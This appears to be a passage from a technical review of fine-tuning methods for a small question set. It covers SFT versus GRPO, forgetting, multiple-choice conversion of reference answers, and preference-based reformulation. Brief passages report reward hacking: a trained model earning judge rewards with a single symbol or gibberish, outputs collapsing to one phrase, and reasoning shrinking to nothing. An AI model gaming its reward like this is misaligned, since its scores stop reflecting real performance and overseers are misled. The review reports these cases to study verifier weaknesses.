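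These results don't show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so the best SFT results needed a successful reinforcement learning run first. Lin and colleagues report no GRPO run with varied prompts, and their GRPO-trained Llama solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on, which makes it a weak baseline. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, so all the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

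The team could vary the prompts with almost no effort, because a program can reword the instructions and relabel or reorder the options on every pass. This variation matters more with a small dataset, because a model trained with SFT for hundreds of passes over 200 questions in one template may learn the template instead of the task.

### The number and source of the demonstrations

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that comparisons usually give SFT too little data. In their setup, GRPO samples eight attempts at each problem, while ordinary SFT trains on one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

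All the SFT solutions included reasoning. Some came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and others from the GRPO-trained model, whose writing should be closer to that of the model before training. This table gives the average score on the 12 benchmarks by source and number of solutions:

| SFT training set | Stronger model | GRPO-trained model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
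| As many solutions as GRPO sampled, about 138,000 | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 30% of its solutions from the stronger model in the smaller set and 10% in the larger. Its final lead over GRPO was 0.6 points, about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so the two methods effectively tied. SFT and GRPO also tied on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with scores of 42.6 and 42.5.

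About 98,600 of the solutions in the larger set had wrong final answers. Adding them to the 39,600 correct ones improved the scores further, perhaps because many contained some correct steps. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of more data, since repeated passes over fewer solutions gave worse results.

Hou and colleagues think that larger sets help because they contain more of the rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138 in all. They trained one model without the solutions that used rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, this model used those methods in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full range of methods. This shows that SFT models reuse the methods they have seen, but not how much of the rise in the average score comes from them.

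Answer format may explain much of the original gap. Random guessing on MMLU-Pro should score about 10%, but the model trained on one solution per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1%, probably because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in many of the model's responses. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for nearly all of GRPO's lead over the best mixture with one solution per problem. On the other ten benchmarks, GRPO averages 44.7 and that mixture averages 44.5.

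The difficulty of training examples may also affect generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies vision-language models, attributes part of the difference to reinforcement learning implicitly selecting medium-difficulty examples, and proposes filtering SFT data to get the same benefit. Chaudhry tried similar filtering with RFT on counting problems, but it did not help.

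### Forgetting and distance from the original model

A model that learns a new task can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities that GRPO and SFT each achieved. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities. The SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting, even though their mathematics and chemistry demonstrations contained reasoning from stronger models that led to correct answers.

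Forgetting closely followed how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this distance with the forward KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. Suppose the original model answers the question about the Earth's atmosphere with "nitrogen" 60% of the time, "N₂" 20% and "oxygen" 20%. If training moves nearly all of oxygen's share to the two correct answers in proportion, the new shares are about 74%, 25% and 1%, and the distance is 0.43. If SFT on demonstrations that always use the symbol leaves 1%, 98% and 1%, the distance is 2.74. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the second has changed far more.

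In a small image-classification network, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the distance explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the forgetting usually seen with SFT comes from the demonstrations and not from the SFT loss.

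Experiments with the chemistry questions tested which part of GRPO protects earlier abilities. A version that trained only on the model's own newly generated correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used fixed correct and incorrect answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current output. RFT should share some of it, particularly if it resamples often.

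In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a simplified classifier in which "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct, but the teacher prefers some wordings. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning this preference from correct demonstrations is enough to cause mistakes on an earlier task, while reinforcement learning causes none. The systematic drift disappears if the teacher uses all the wordings equally. This is a toy model, but it suggests that the team might benefit from demonstrations in more than one expert's style.

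Later experiments partly support this account. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot-control models that learn a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning. It points out that SFT raises the probability of a demonstrated action, however unlikely that action was under the original model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that models trained on science questions learned faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning but forgot more. However, how far the model's outputs moved from the original didn't fully predict the forgetting, and SFT also disrupted more of the model's internal circuits.

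Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in succession, with about 1,400 to 8,000 examples each. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, both caused severe forgetting of the earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty didn't reduce the forgetting, and it slowed learning on the new tasks.

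Luo and colleagues argue that distance on the new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. They prove a bound that uses the distance on the old task instead:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens and $\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average distance per token. The bound is very loose. With 0/1 rewards and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, it guarantees that the loss is at most 10 percentage points only if the average distance per token is below 0.00002.

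Shenfeld and colleagues tested long-established abilities after one round of training, whereas Luo and colleagues tested skills the model had only just learned, which may be easier to lose. The team plans one round of training, so its situation is closer to that of Shenfeld and colleagues.

### How far the slogan applies to a few hundred questions

None of the main comparisons used a training set as small as the team's, and only one searched widely for good settings for both methods:

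| Study | Training set | What SFT imitated | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 800,000 card hands; 1,000 routes | Answers without free reasoning | Search for the card game with images only |
| Lin and colleagues | 10,000 card hands; 3,981 Sokoban moves | Answers, with and without reasoning | One reported setting per method |
| Hou and colleagues | 17,391 problems; up to 138,264 solutions | Reasoning and answers | One reported setting per method |
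| Shenfeld and colleagues | Sizes not given for the language models | Reasoning and answers in mathematics and chemistry | Wide search for both methods |

The slogan is most likely to hold if the team fine-tunes on bare answers, such as option letters, in a single prompt template. Pan and colleagues trained their SFT model only on the answer letters for 600 MRI questions, and it got worse on X-rays. The slogan is a poor guide when the training data has varied prompts and written reasoning, although the team would have to buy or generate the reasoning.

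Hou and colleagues' other remedy, training on many solutions to each problem, may not work as well with so few questions. Chaudhry's RFT models did worse than GRPO even with an average of about 80 correct attempts per problem. Those attempts came from the model before training, whereas Hou and colleagues' best solutions came mostly from a model already trained with GRPO, and a team that has such a model has little need for SFT.

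The evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning is stronger, because Shenfeld and colleagues tuned both methods, but how much a model forgets after training on 200 questions is unknown. The team could measure this by running a few general benchmarks before and after training. It could also estimate how far training has moved the model from the original on the team's questions, by sampling answers from the original model and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

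## Turning a reference answer into a multiple-choice item

A verifier is hard to write when the reference answer is a sentence or two of explanation. Suppose one of the team's 200 questions asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. The expert's reference answer is: "Air pressure falls with height. Water boils when the pressure of its vapour equals the pressure of the surrounding air, and on a mountain that happens at a lower temperature."

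### Why free text is hard to reward

The simplest verifier is exact match, which gives a reward of 1 only if the response matches the reference word for word. A model might correctly answer that less atmosphere pushes down on the water, so steam bubbles can form before the water reaches 100 °C, and still get a reward of 0 because its wording differs from the reference.

Verifiers for mathematics are more flexible because they have rules for recognising that 1/2 equals 0.5, but they still reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of them. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On general science questions, one verifier accepted just 47% of the correct answers. According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of these false rejections is ordinary language in the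 response or the reference.

Rule-based matching can also reject correct short answers. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o questions about images and told it to reply in a few words if possible. It scored 32% under rule-based matching and 88% after people corrected the mistaken rejections.

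In GRPO, a false rejection can penalise a correct answer. If four of eight rollouts are correct but the verifier accepts only one, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other three get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. Training then favours the reference's wording over other correct wordings.

Partial credit for shared words is one alternative. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used GRPO to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared an exact-match reward with token-F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Marie Skłodowska Curie" and the response is "Marie Curie", the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the reward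 is 0.8. A third reward added a minimum of 0.1 for any response in the right format.

This table shows the average exact-match rate (%) across seven benchmarks for each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with a minimum for format | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Token-F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
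| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

The exact-match reward came last in all three runs, even though the test was also scored by exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that most groups of five rollouts contained no exact match and therefore gave no training signal. They didn't record how often this happened, but the updates were smallest under exact match in every run. Models trained with exact match also failed to finish more often. On questions that needed several searches, they gave no answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the minimum.

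The result is only suggestive. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would still come last in all three runs about 4% of the time. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks. The third exact-match run recovered to 31.8% when training continued to step 310. The training set was also larger than the team's, since one pass took about 312 steps.

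Token-F1 suits names and dates better than explanations. A response that copied the expert's answer about boiling water but replaced "falls" with "rises" would be wrong and still score above 0.95.

A language model can instead judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Strong judges are accurate on ordinary responses. In a sample of 1,000 that Huang and colleagues checked, GPT-4o's verdicts almost always matched those of human annotators. But during reinforcement learning, the model being trained can find wrong responses that the judge accepts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. After about 450 training iterations, however, the model being trained had learned to get rewards from this judge by producing a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar case in which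 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

Judges can still be useful. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points over a rule-based verifier by having an untuned judge review only the answers that the rules had rejected, though training took 25.7% longer. A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning showed no sign of being exploited. But for the team, 500 passes over 200 questions, with eight rollouts per question on each pass, would mean up to 800,000 calls to a judge. An update to the judge could also change the rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o gave scores 6% higher than another for the same responses.

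Some methods use no checker and instead reward the model based on the probability it gives the reference answer after its own reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one such reward separated right from wrong answers better than a rule-based or model-based verifier, but that these rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### Converting one question

Multiple choice avoids the matching problem by fixing the wording of every possible answer in advance. Questions whose answer is a number or a single standard term may not need conversion. Some teams convert in the opposite direction. For example, *FEVO* (2025), a financial reasoning project, rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to prevent reward hacking, producing 32,000 questions whose answers a program could easily compare. The question about boiling water has no such short answer, so it is a good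 candidate for multiple choice.

The team first writes the key by shortening the expert's answer to one claim that fully answers the question: "The air pressure is lower, so the water's vapour pressure reaches it with less heating." The expert should approve this sentence, because shortening can change the meaning. This is also a good time to check the original answers for mistakes, especially on questions that the model never gets right. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected 8,922 mathematics problems that a model had failed 64 times each, and kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's majority answer agreed with the key. Some of the others were too hard for GPT-5.4, but many had wrong keys, missing figures or incomplete wording.

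Next, a language model writes more distractors than the item needs. It helps to ask for particular kinds of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o propose distractors for five types of error, such as misunderstanding a concept or reasoning badly, then review them and select the hardest. On one benchmark, four test models averaged 40.7% with these distractors, 46.0% with distractors from a simple prompt and 41.8% with the original human-written ones. For the question about boiling water, the language model might propose:

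- The air is colder, so the water loses heat faster and starts to boil sooner.
- Gravity is weaker, so water molecules break away from the liquid more easily.
- The air pressure is lower, so the water takes in heat from the flame faster.
- The atmosphere presses less on the water, so steam bubbles can form sooner.

The team then checks that each distractor is false and differs in meaning from the key. The fourth fails because it paraphrases the key. A text-comparison program wouldn't detect this because the two share few words. The other three begin with true statements but draw the wrong conclusion, so the checker has to judge the whole explanation. The third also prevents the model from identifying the key by the word "pressure" alone.

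A language model can do some of this checking. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item from 1 to 5 on whether it had exactly one correct answer, and compared the ratings with human judgments of 2,400 items. People judged 95% of the items rated 5 to be valid, 84% of those rated 4 and 51% of those rated 1. Even if all of the team's 200 items were rated 5, about ten would probably be flawed. When Zhang and colleagues skipped repairing low-rated items, the test models' average accuracy fell from 40.7% to 37.8%. A set of items can therefore seem harder partly because some have two right answers.

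Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts agreed on the validity of only 81% of 150 generated questions about public health, and a third helped settle the rest. *SuperGPQA* (2025) reports that crowd workers were poor judges of generated distractors. The team should therefore use its own experts and give them written criteria. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends the rubrics that educators use, which require distractors to be wrong, free of giveaway clues and not too easy to rule out.

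The options should also match in style and length. An expert wrote the original key and a language model wrote the distractors, so the key might stand out by being longer, more cautious or more technical. In this item, all four options have 13 to 15 words and the same structure. The team could use one language model to reword all four options, as long as the expert then rechecks them.

A program should put the options in random order, because language models place the key unevenly. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models and five vision-language models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models often put the key at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models favoured B, and nearly all of them used D too rarely. Asking for a balanced distribution helped, but smaller models still struggled. A program can shuffle the options again on every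 training pass at almost no cost. After one shuffle, the item might be:

Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level?
(A) The air is colder, so the water loses heat faster and boils sooner.
(B) Gravity is weaker, so water molecules escape the liquid more easily.
(C) The air pressure is lower, so the water's vapour pressure matches it with less heating.
(D) The air pressure is lower, so the water takes in heat from the flame faster.

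The program records C as the key for this shuffle. The prompt instructs the model to reason first and then put its final letter in a box. The verifier compares that letter with C.

### What the letter check verifies

For a rollout $o$, the reward is

$$r(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell(o) = k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell(o)$ is the letter in the box and $k$ is the recorded key. A response without a readable letter gets 0. The only thing this verifies is that the chosen letter agrees with the recorded key.

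The verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches C by a false argument gets the same reward as one that explains vapour pressure correctly. It also doesn't test whether the model can write the answer without seeing the options. A model could learn to recognise option C and still give a confused explanation when it has no options, as Pan and colleagues' model did on some MRI questions.

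If the recorded key is wrong, the reward is wrong too. Suppose the correct answer is C, but a clerical error makes A the key, and six of eight rollouts choose C while two choose A. Each rollout that chose C gets an advantage of −0.58, and each that chose A gets +1.73. Sampling more rollouts doesn't average out the error, because the verifier uses the same wrong key every time.

*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that replaced correct mathematics answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A few wrong answers among 200 questions might therefore do limited damage overall, though they would still teach the model wrong answers to those questions. The review reports that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked in that experiment.

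The key can be the better of two complete responses rather than a fact, as in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025). The program checks the letter the same way in either case.

### Rewarding answers the model would rarely write

Showing the correct answer among the options lets the model earn a reward for an answer it would almost never produce by itself. Chen and colleagues tested this on their 958 hard mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed all 64 attempts at each original problem, but with four options it answered 33.8% correctly. If every problem had that pass rate, 96% of groups of eight attempts would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

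Many of those successes were probably luck. If the model knew some answers and picked uniformly at random among the options for the rest, a score of 33.8% would mean that it knew about 12% of the answers and guessed another 22% correctly, so about two thirds of its rewards would be for lucky guesses.

Chen and colleagues required the model to give the value of the chosen option instead of its letter, because they expected this to transfer better to open-ended questions. The team could similarly ask the model to copy the text of its chosen option, although copying a sentence is still much easier than writing one. Exact match would then work, because the prompt contains the required wording.

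Their full method starts each problem with four options, then moves to ten options, then to the original question with part of the answer shown, and then to the original question alone. A problem moves up a level when the model gets it right in at least half of its attempts. This table gives accuracy (%) after training on the 958 problems. The hard test has 192 new problems that the Qwen model had also failed 64 times each.

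| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO on the original questions | GRPO with the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard test | 0.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| | Average of six benchmarks | 35.9 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hard test | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| | Average of six benchmarks | 13.2 | 9.9 | 17.7 |

The tests scored answers rather than option letters, so the gains weren't limited to choosing a letter. But multiple choice alone helped much less. In a separate experiment with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the Qwen model, training only on four-option items lowered accuracy on a set of very hard problems from 15.7% to 14.8% and raised it on MATH500 from 78.8% to 79.8%. Adding the questions with partly hidden answers raised the scores to 18.4% and 82.6%. The team would probably do better to mix its multiple-choice items with formats that make the model produce some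 of the answer. Hiding digits works for numbers, but for an explanation the team would have to hide words or phrases, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

### Multiple-choice items from masked text

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) applied this kind of conversion to a much larger body of text, using a method that doesn't need a question with a short reference answer. GPT-5 found several consecutive reasoning steps in a text and replaced them with a mask. The removed text became the correct answer, and GPT-5 wrote at least ten distractors of similar style and length. The model in training was given the masked text with the options in random order and had to choose the one that belonged in the gap.

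One example is a textbook answer about what happens when ammonia is added to a copper sulphate solution. GPT-5 removed the equation in which ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. The options are several similar equations with different products, and the model answering the question has to pick the one that leads to the next step.

Verifiers usually can't handle the source texts, which were mathematical proofs from a competition forum, programming problems without test cases, and free-form answers from university textbooks. The resulting dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, has more than 700,000 items. Lu and colleagues considered these items good enough to use without further filtering, but they don't report how many had a wrong answer key or a second correct option.

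Most mathematics items with three options were too easy for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, because it could eliminate options by looking for flaws in them. With nine options, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once in 16 attempts on over 70% of the items.

They also tried the items without options, using a language model to judge what the model wrote for the gap. Over 83% of these items had no correct attempt, mainly because the model didn't follow the instruction to fill the gap and instead solved the whole problem from the beginning. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary open-ended questions would be that hard. The team's questions ask for a direct answer, so their open-ended versions might work better.

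The 70% figure is also less impressive than it seems, because a model guessing at random among nine options would get both right and wrong answers on 85% of items in 16 attempts. The figure shows that most items could give GRPO a training signal, but the results after training are better evidence that the signal was useful.

Those results were good. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had stopped improving on its original training data, a collection of 136,000 examples, because it now got about three quarters of them either always right or always wrong. Lu and colleagues continued its training for 1,100 GPU-hours, with and without the new items. They did a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had stopped improving after about 300 steps. This table gives the changes in accuracy (percentage points) from continued training:

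| Model | Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Original data only | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| | With the new items | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Original data only | −1.29 | +0.43 | −1.52 |
| | With the new items | +2.18 | +2.24 | +2.40 |

The mathematics and programming benchmarks require the model to produce an answer or working code, so practice at choosing options also helped with tasks that offered no options. The science score is weaker evidence of this transfer because it comes from GPQA Diamond, whose 198 questions are normally multiple-choice. The Qwen model also improved slightly on logic puzzles, from 80.1% to 81.3%, but continued training on the original data also raised its score, to 81.1%.

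The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiple-choice format. The new items introduced new subject matter as well as a new format, and the Qwen model trained on them for 270 more steps, compared with 156 more on the original data. The experiment shows that multiple choice can make otherwise unusable text useful for reinforcement learning, but it remains unclear whether multiple choice is better than another way of training on the same text.

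Lu and colleagues also made about 180,000 cybersecurity items, mostly from web pages. GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a useful passage from each page, and the researchers removed items that the model got right in all 16 attempts. After 100 steps of training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three cybersecurity benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from CTI-MCQ, where accuracy rose from 63.4% to 73.8%. Scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. CTI-MCQ is itself multiple-choice, so some of its gain may come from practice with the format.

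These items may contain a shortcut because a person usually wrote the key and a language model wrote every distractor. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell them apart using simple features such as rare words and sentence length. Given a key and a distractor, the classifier would rank them correctly about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. In all ten programming items that Xin inspected, each distractor was the correct code with one small change, such as ">" in place of "<".

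Xin then trained a small model for 60 steps on the original items and another on items with every option reworded. The first relied no more on signs of human writing than the second. But on the reworded test items, both scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so this comparison could easily have missed a shortcut.

### Applying the method to 200 questions

GooseReason-0.7M is 3,500 times the size of the team's 200-question set. Much of its value probably comes from its range of new material, which 200 questions can't provide. Lu and colleagues don't report training on a small subset, so the team can't use their results to predict its own gains.

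The masking method could still give the team more items. Masking each step of an expert's five-step solution in turn would give up to five items, so 200 such solutions would give up to 1,000. These items would cover the same 200 topics, and the text around one gap could reveal the answer to another, so all the items from one solution should go in either the training set or the test set. The method also requires worked solutions, because a two-sentence reference answer has little to mask.

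Adding options makes guessing harder but requires more distractors, all of which someone has to check. Random guessing succeeds 11% of the time with nine options and 25% with four, but 200 nine-option items need 1,600 distractors, compared with 600 for four-option items. If each distractor has a 1% chance of being correct by accident, about 8% of the nine-option items will have a second right answer, compared with 3% of the four-option ones. Distractor quality also matters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that training can work even with two options if the distractor is strong.

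The team could check this with a small test before training. It could convert 20 questions into both four-option and nine-option items, sample each version 16 times, and compare the pass rates with the 25% and 11% expected from guessing. If the model scores close to those rates on both versions, most of its rewards would come from guessing, and the team should look for easier questions or add demonstrations first. If the model is almost always right with four options but not with nine, the extra distractors are probably worth checking.

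## Choosing between responses when no single answer is right

Some requests, such as those for a poem or for advice about a difficult conversation, have no reference answer to convert into a multiple-choice question. But an expert can usually say which of two responses is better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, use these preferences as answer keys. Their method, developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu, is called verifiable multiple-choice reformulation (VMR).

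### A preference as the key

Each training item contains a request $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. A program labels the two responses A and B in random order. The model reasons about which is better and puts a letter in a box. Training maximises

$$J_{\text{choice}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\,\{y^+,\,y^-\})}\big[R(o)\big]$$

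where $o$ is the model's output and $R(o)$ is 1 if the boxed letter belongs to the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

The reward is verifiable in the sense that the chosen letter either matches the label or doesn't, but the label only records a preference. One item offers two sets of instructions for making herb tea. The first uses a saucepan and a sieve, and the second uses an infuser and suggests adding honey. Suppose 70% of readers would prefer the first, and the label comes from one reader. There is a 30% chance that this reader prefers the second, in which case the verifier would reward that choice on every pass. A majority vote of three readers would reduce the chance to about 22%. Experts can't settle the disagreement by looking up the answer, as they could with a disputed fact, because each reader may be right about their own taste.

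The letter can also contradict the reasoning. In a sample output for the tea item, the model writes that the first set of instructions (A) is better and then boxes B. If the label were B, GRPO would reinforce the argument for A along with the letter.

Many models predict such preferences poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested seven reward models (networks trained on preferences to score responses) and 14 language-model judges on subjective writing preferences. Reward models that gave a score directly averaged 52.7% accuracy and the judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached about 82%. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that current preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. VMR also has the model reason before it chooses, which may help. But the model could still learn to spot faults without learning much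 about what makes a poem good.

With two options, a random guess earns the reward half the time, and the labels on 200 pairs hold at most half as much information as the answer keys for 200 four-option questions.

### Why choices alone were not enough

In a revised version of the paper, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang and colleagues report that responses became much shorter when they trained the model only on multiple-choice items. This is probably because the final response to such an item is little more than a letter, so nothing in the reward encourages longer writing.

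They therefore added a small term for writing. On 5% of the prompts, the model also writes a response $y$, which a reward model scores:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{choice}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{5\%}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{RM}(x, y)\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The method still depends on a reward model, though much less than ordinary training with one does.

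Other developers have had similar trouble with parts of the output that the main reward does not score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training with a judge that was not given the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers also rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. Mixing judge-scored and program-checked prompts in a 70:30 ratio also failed, so combining two kinds of reward does not always work. Teams using VMR would benefit from checking the length of the model's ordinary responses throughout training.

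### Benchmark results

The original experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on about 20,000 preference triples and an equal number of writing prompts scored by a reward model. Two comparison runs used only the reward model. One trained on the writing prompts, and the other also had the 14B model write responses to the requests from the triples.

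| Benchmark | Scored by | Before training | Reward model, writing prompts | Reward model, both sets | VMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 7.32 | 7.88 | 7.23 | 8.43 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Model judge | 15.54 | 28.78 | 23.98 | 39.41 |
| WildBench | Model judge | 1.98 | 1.57 | 1.37 | 3.28 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Model judge | 69.73 | 74.24 | 69.45 | 75.65 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | Model judge | 2.50 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 6.22 |
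| IFEval | Program | 72.83 | 75.05 | 73.20 | 76.71 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | Program | 72.97 | 74.79 | 75.43 | 75.65 |
| IFBench | Program | 18.71 | 23.13 | 22.79 | 24.15 |
| Average | | 32.70 | 36.28 | 34.86 | 38.69 |

VMR came first on every benchmark, but AlpacaEval accounts for more than half of its 2.4-point average lead over the better comparison run. Without AlpacaEval, the lead is 1.2 points. The benchmarks also use different scales, so a large improvement on MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, barely affects the average. On the three benchmarks scored by programs, VMR led the same run by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

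The judges weren't simply rewarding longer responses, since the VMR model's responses on AlpacaEval averaged 329 words and those from the better comparison run averaged 326. The VMR model's reasoning was also 28% shorter. But judges can have other biases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked models to write missing sections of academic papers and found that standard model judges preferred text from GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8 to high-quality human writing. A higher score from a judge is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the result.

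The revised version tested two distilled reasoning models and one ordinary instruct model on seven benchmarks. It again used about 20,000 triples and gave each method the same number of samples. VMR's average lead over training with a reward model was 3.29 points for one reasoning model. For the other, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the lead was 2.6 points in the paper's introduction but 2.30 in its results table. The lead was only 0.50 points for the instruct model, so the method may depend on a model that already reasons at length before it answers.

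When both methods trained on the same prompts, VMR led by 1.75 points. Some of the larger leads may therefore come from the choice of prompts rather than the multiple-choice format.

### Whether learning to judge improves writing

VMR assumes that a model that gets better at recognising good responses will also write better ones. Its results can't establish this, because the runs that scored well also used a reward model to train the model to write responses. The run that used the same requests without the choices did worse, which suggests that the choices helped. But adding those requests to reward-model training lowered the average from 36.28 to 34.86, so that run may have done worse because the reward model scored responses to them inaccurately. A team that tries VMR should also train with the reward-model term alone to see how much the choices add.

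Programming, where tests decide which answers are right, provides cleaner evidence. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems and put them in groups of four, each with at least one correct and one incorrect program. They then used GRPO to reward the model for ranking the correct programs above the incorrect ones, but never for writing a program. Even so, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 65.4% to 68.5%. Training the same model to write programs, with a reward for passing the tests, gave 67.1%.

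The benefit depended on both the training method and the reward. SFT on correct rankings from a larger model improved the model's judgment but left its pass@1 at 65.4%. When GRPO rewarded only the model's top choice, pass@1 stayed at 65% to 66%. Jiao and colleagues attribute the advantage of a full ranking to its extra comparisons. A group with two correct and two incorrect programs has four comparisons between a correct and an incorrect program, while a VMR pair has one, so VMR may be missing some of the benefit. Ranking three or four responses would provide more comparisons, but someone would have to supply the preferences.

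Learning to judge solutions also helped in mathematics. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 113,000 problems. Training it to mark solutions right or wrong raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 74.0% to 75.9%, almost as much as ordinary RLVR (76.1%). Training it first to mark solutions and then to solve problems raised the average to 79.8%, with the same total number of steps as ordinary RLVR.

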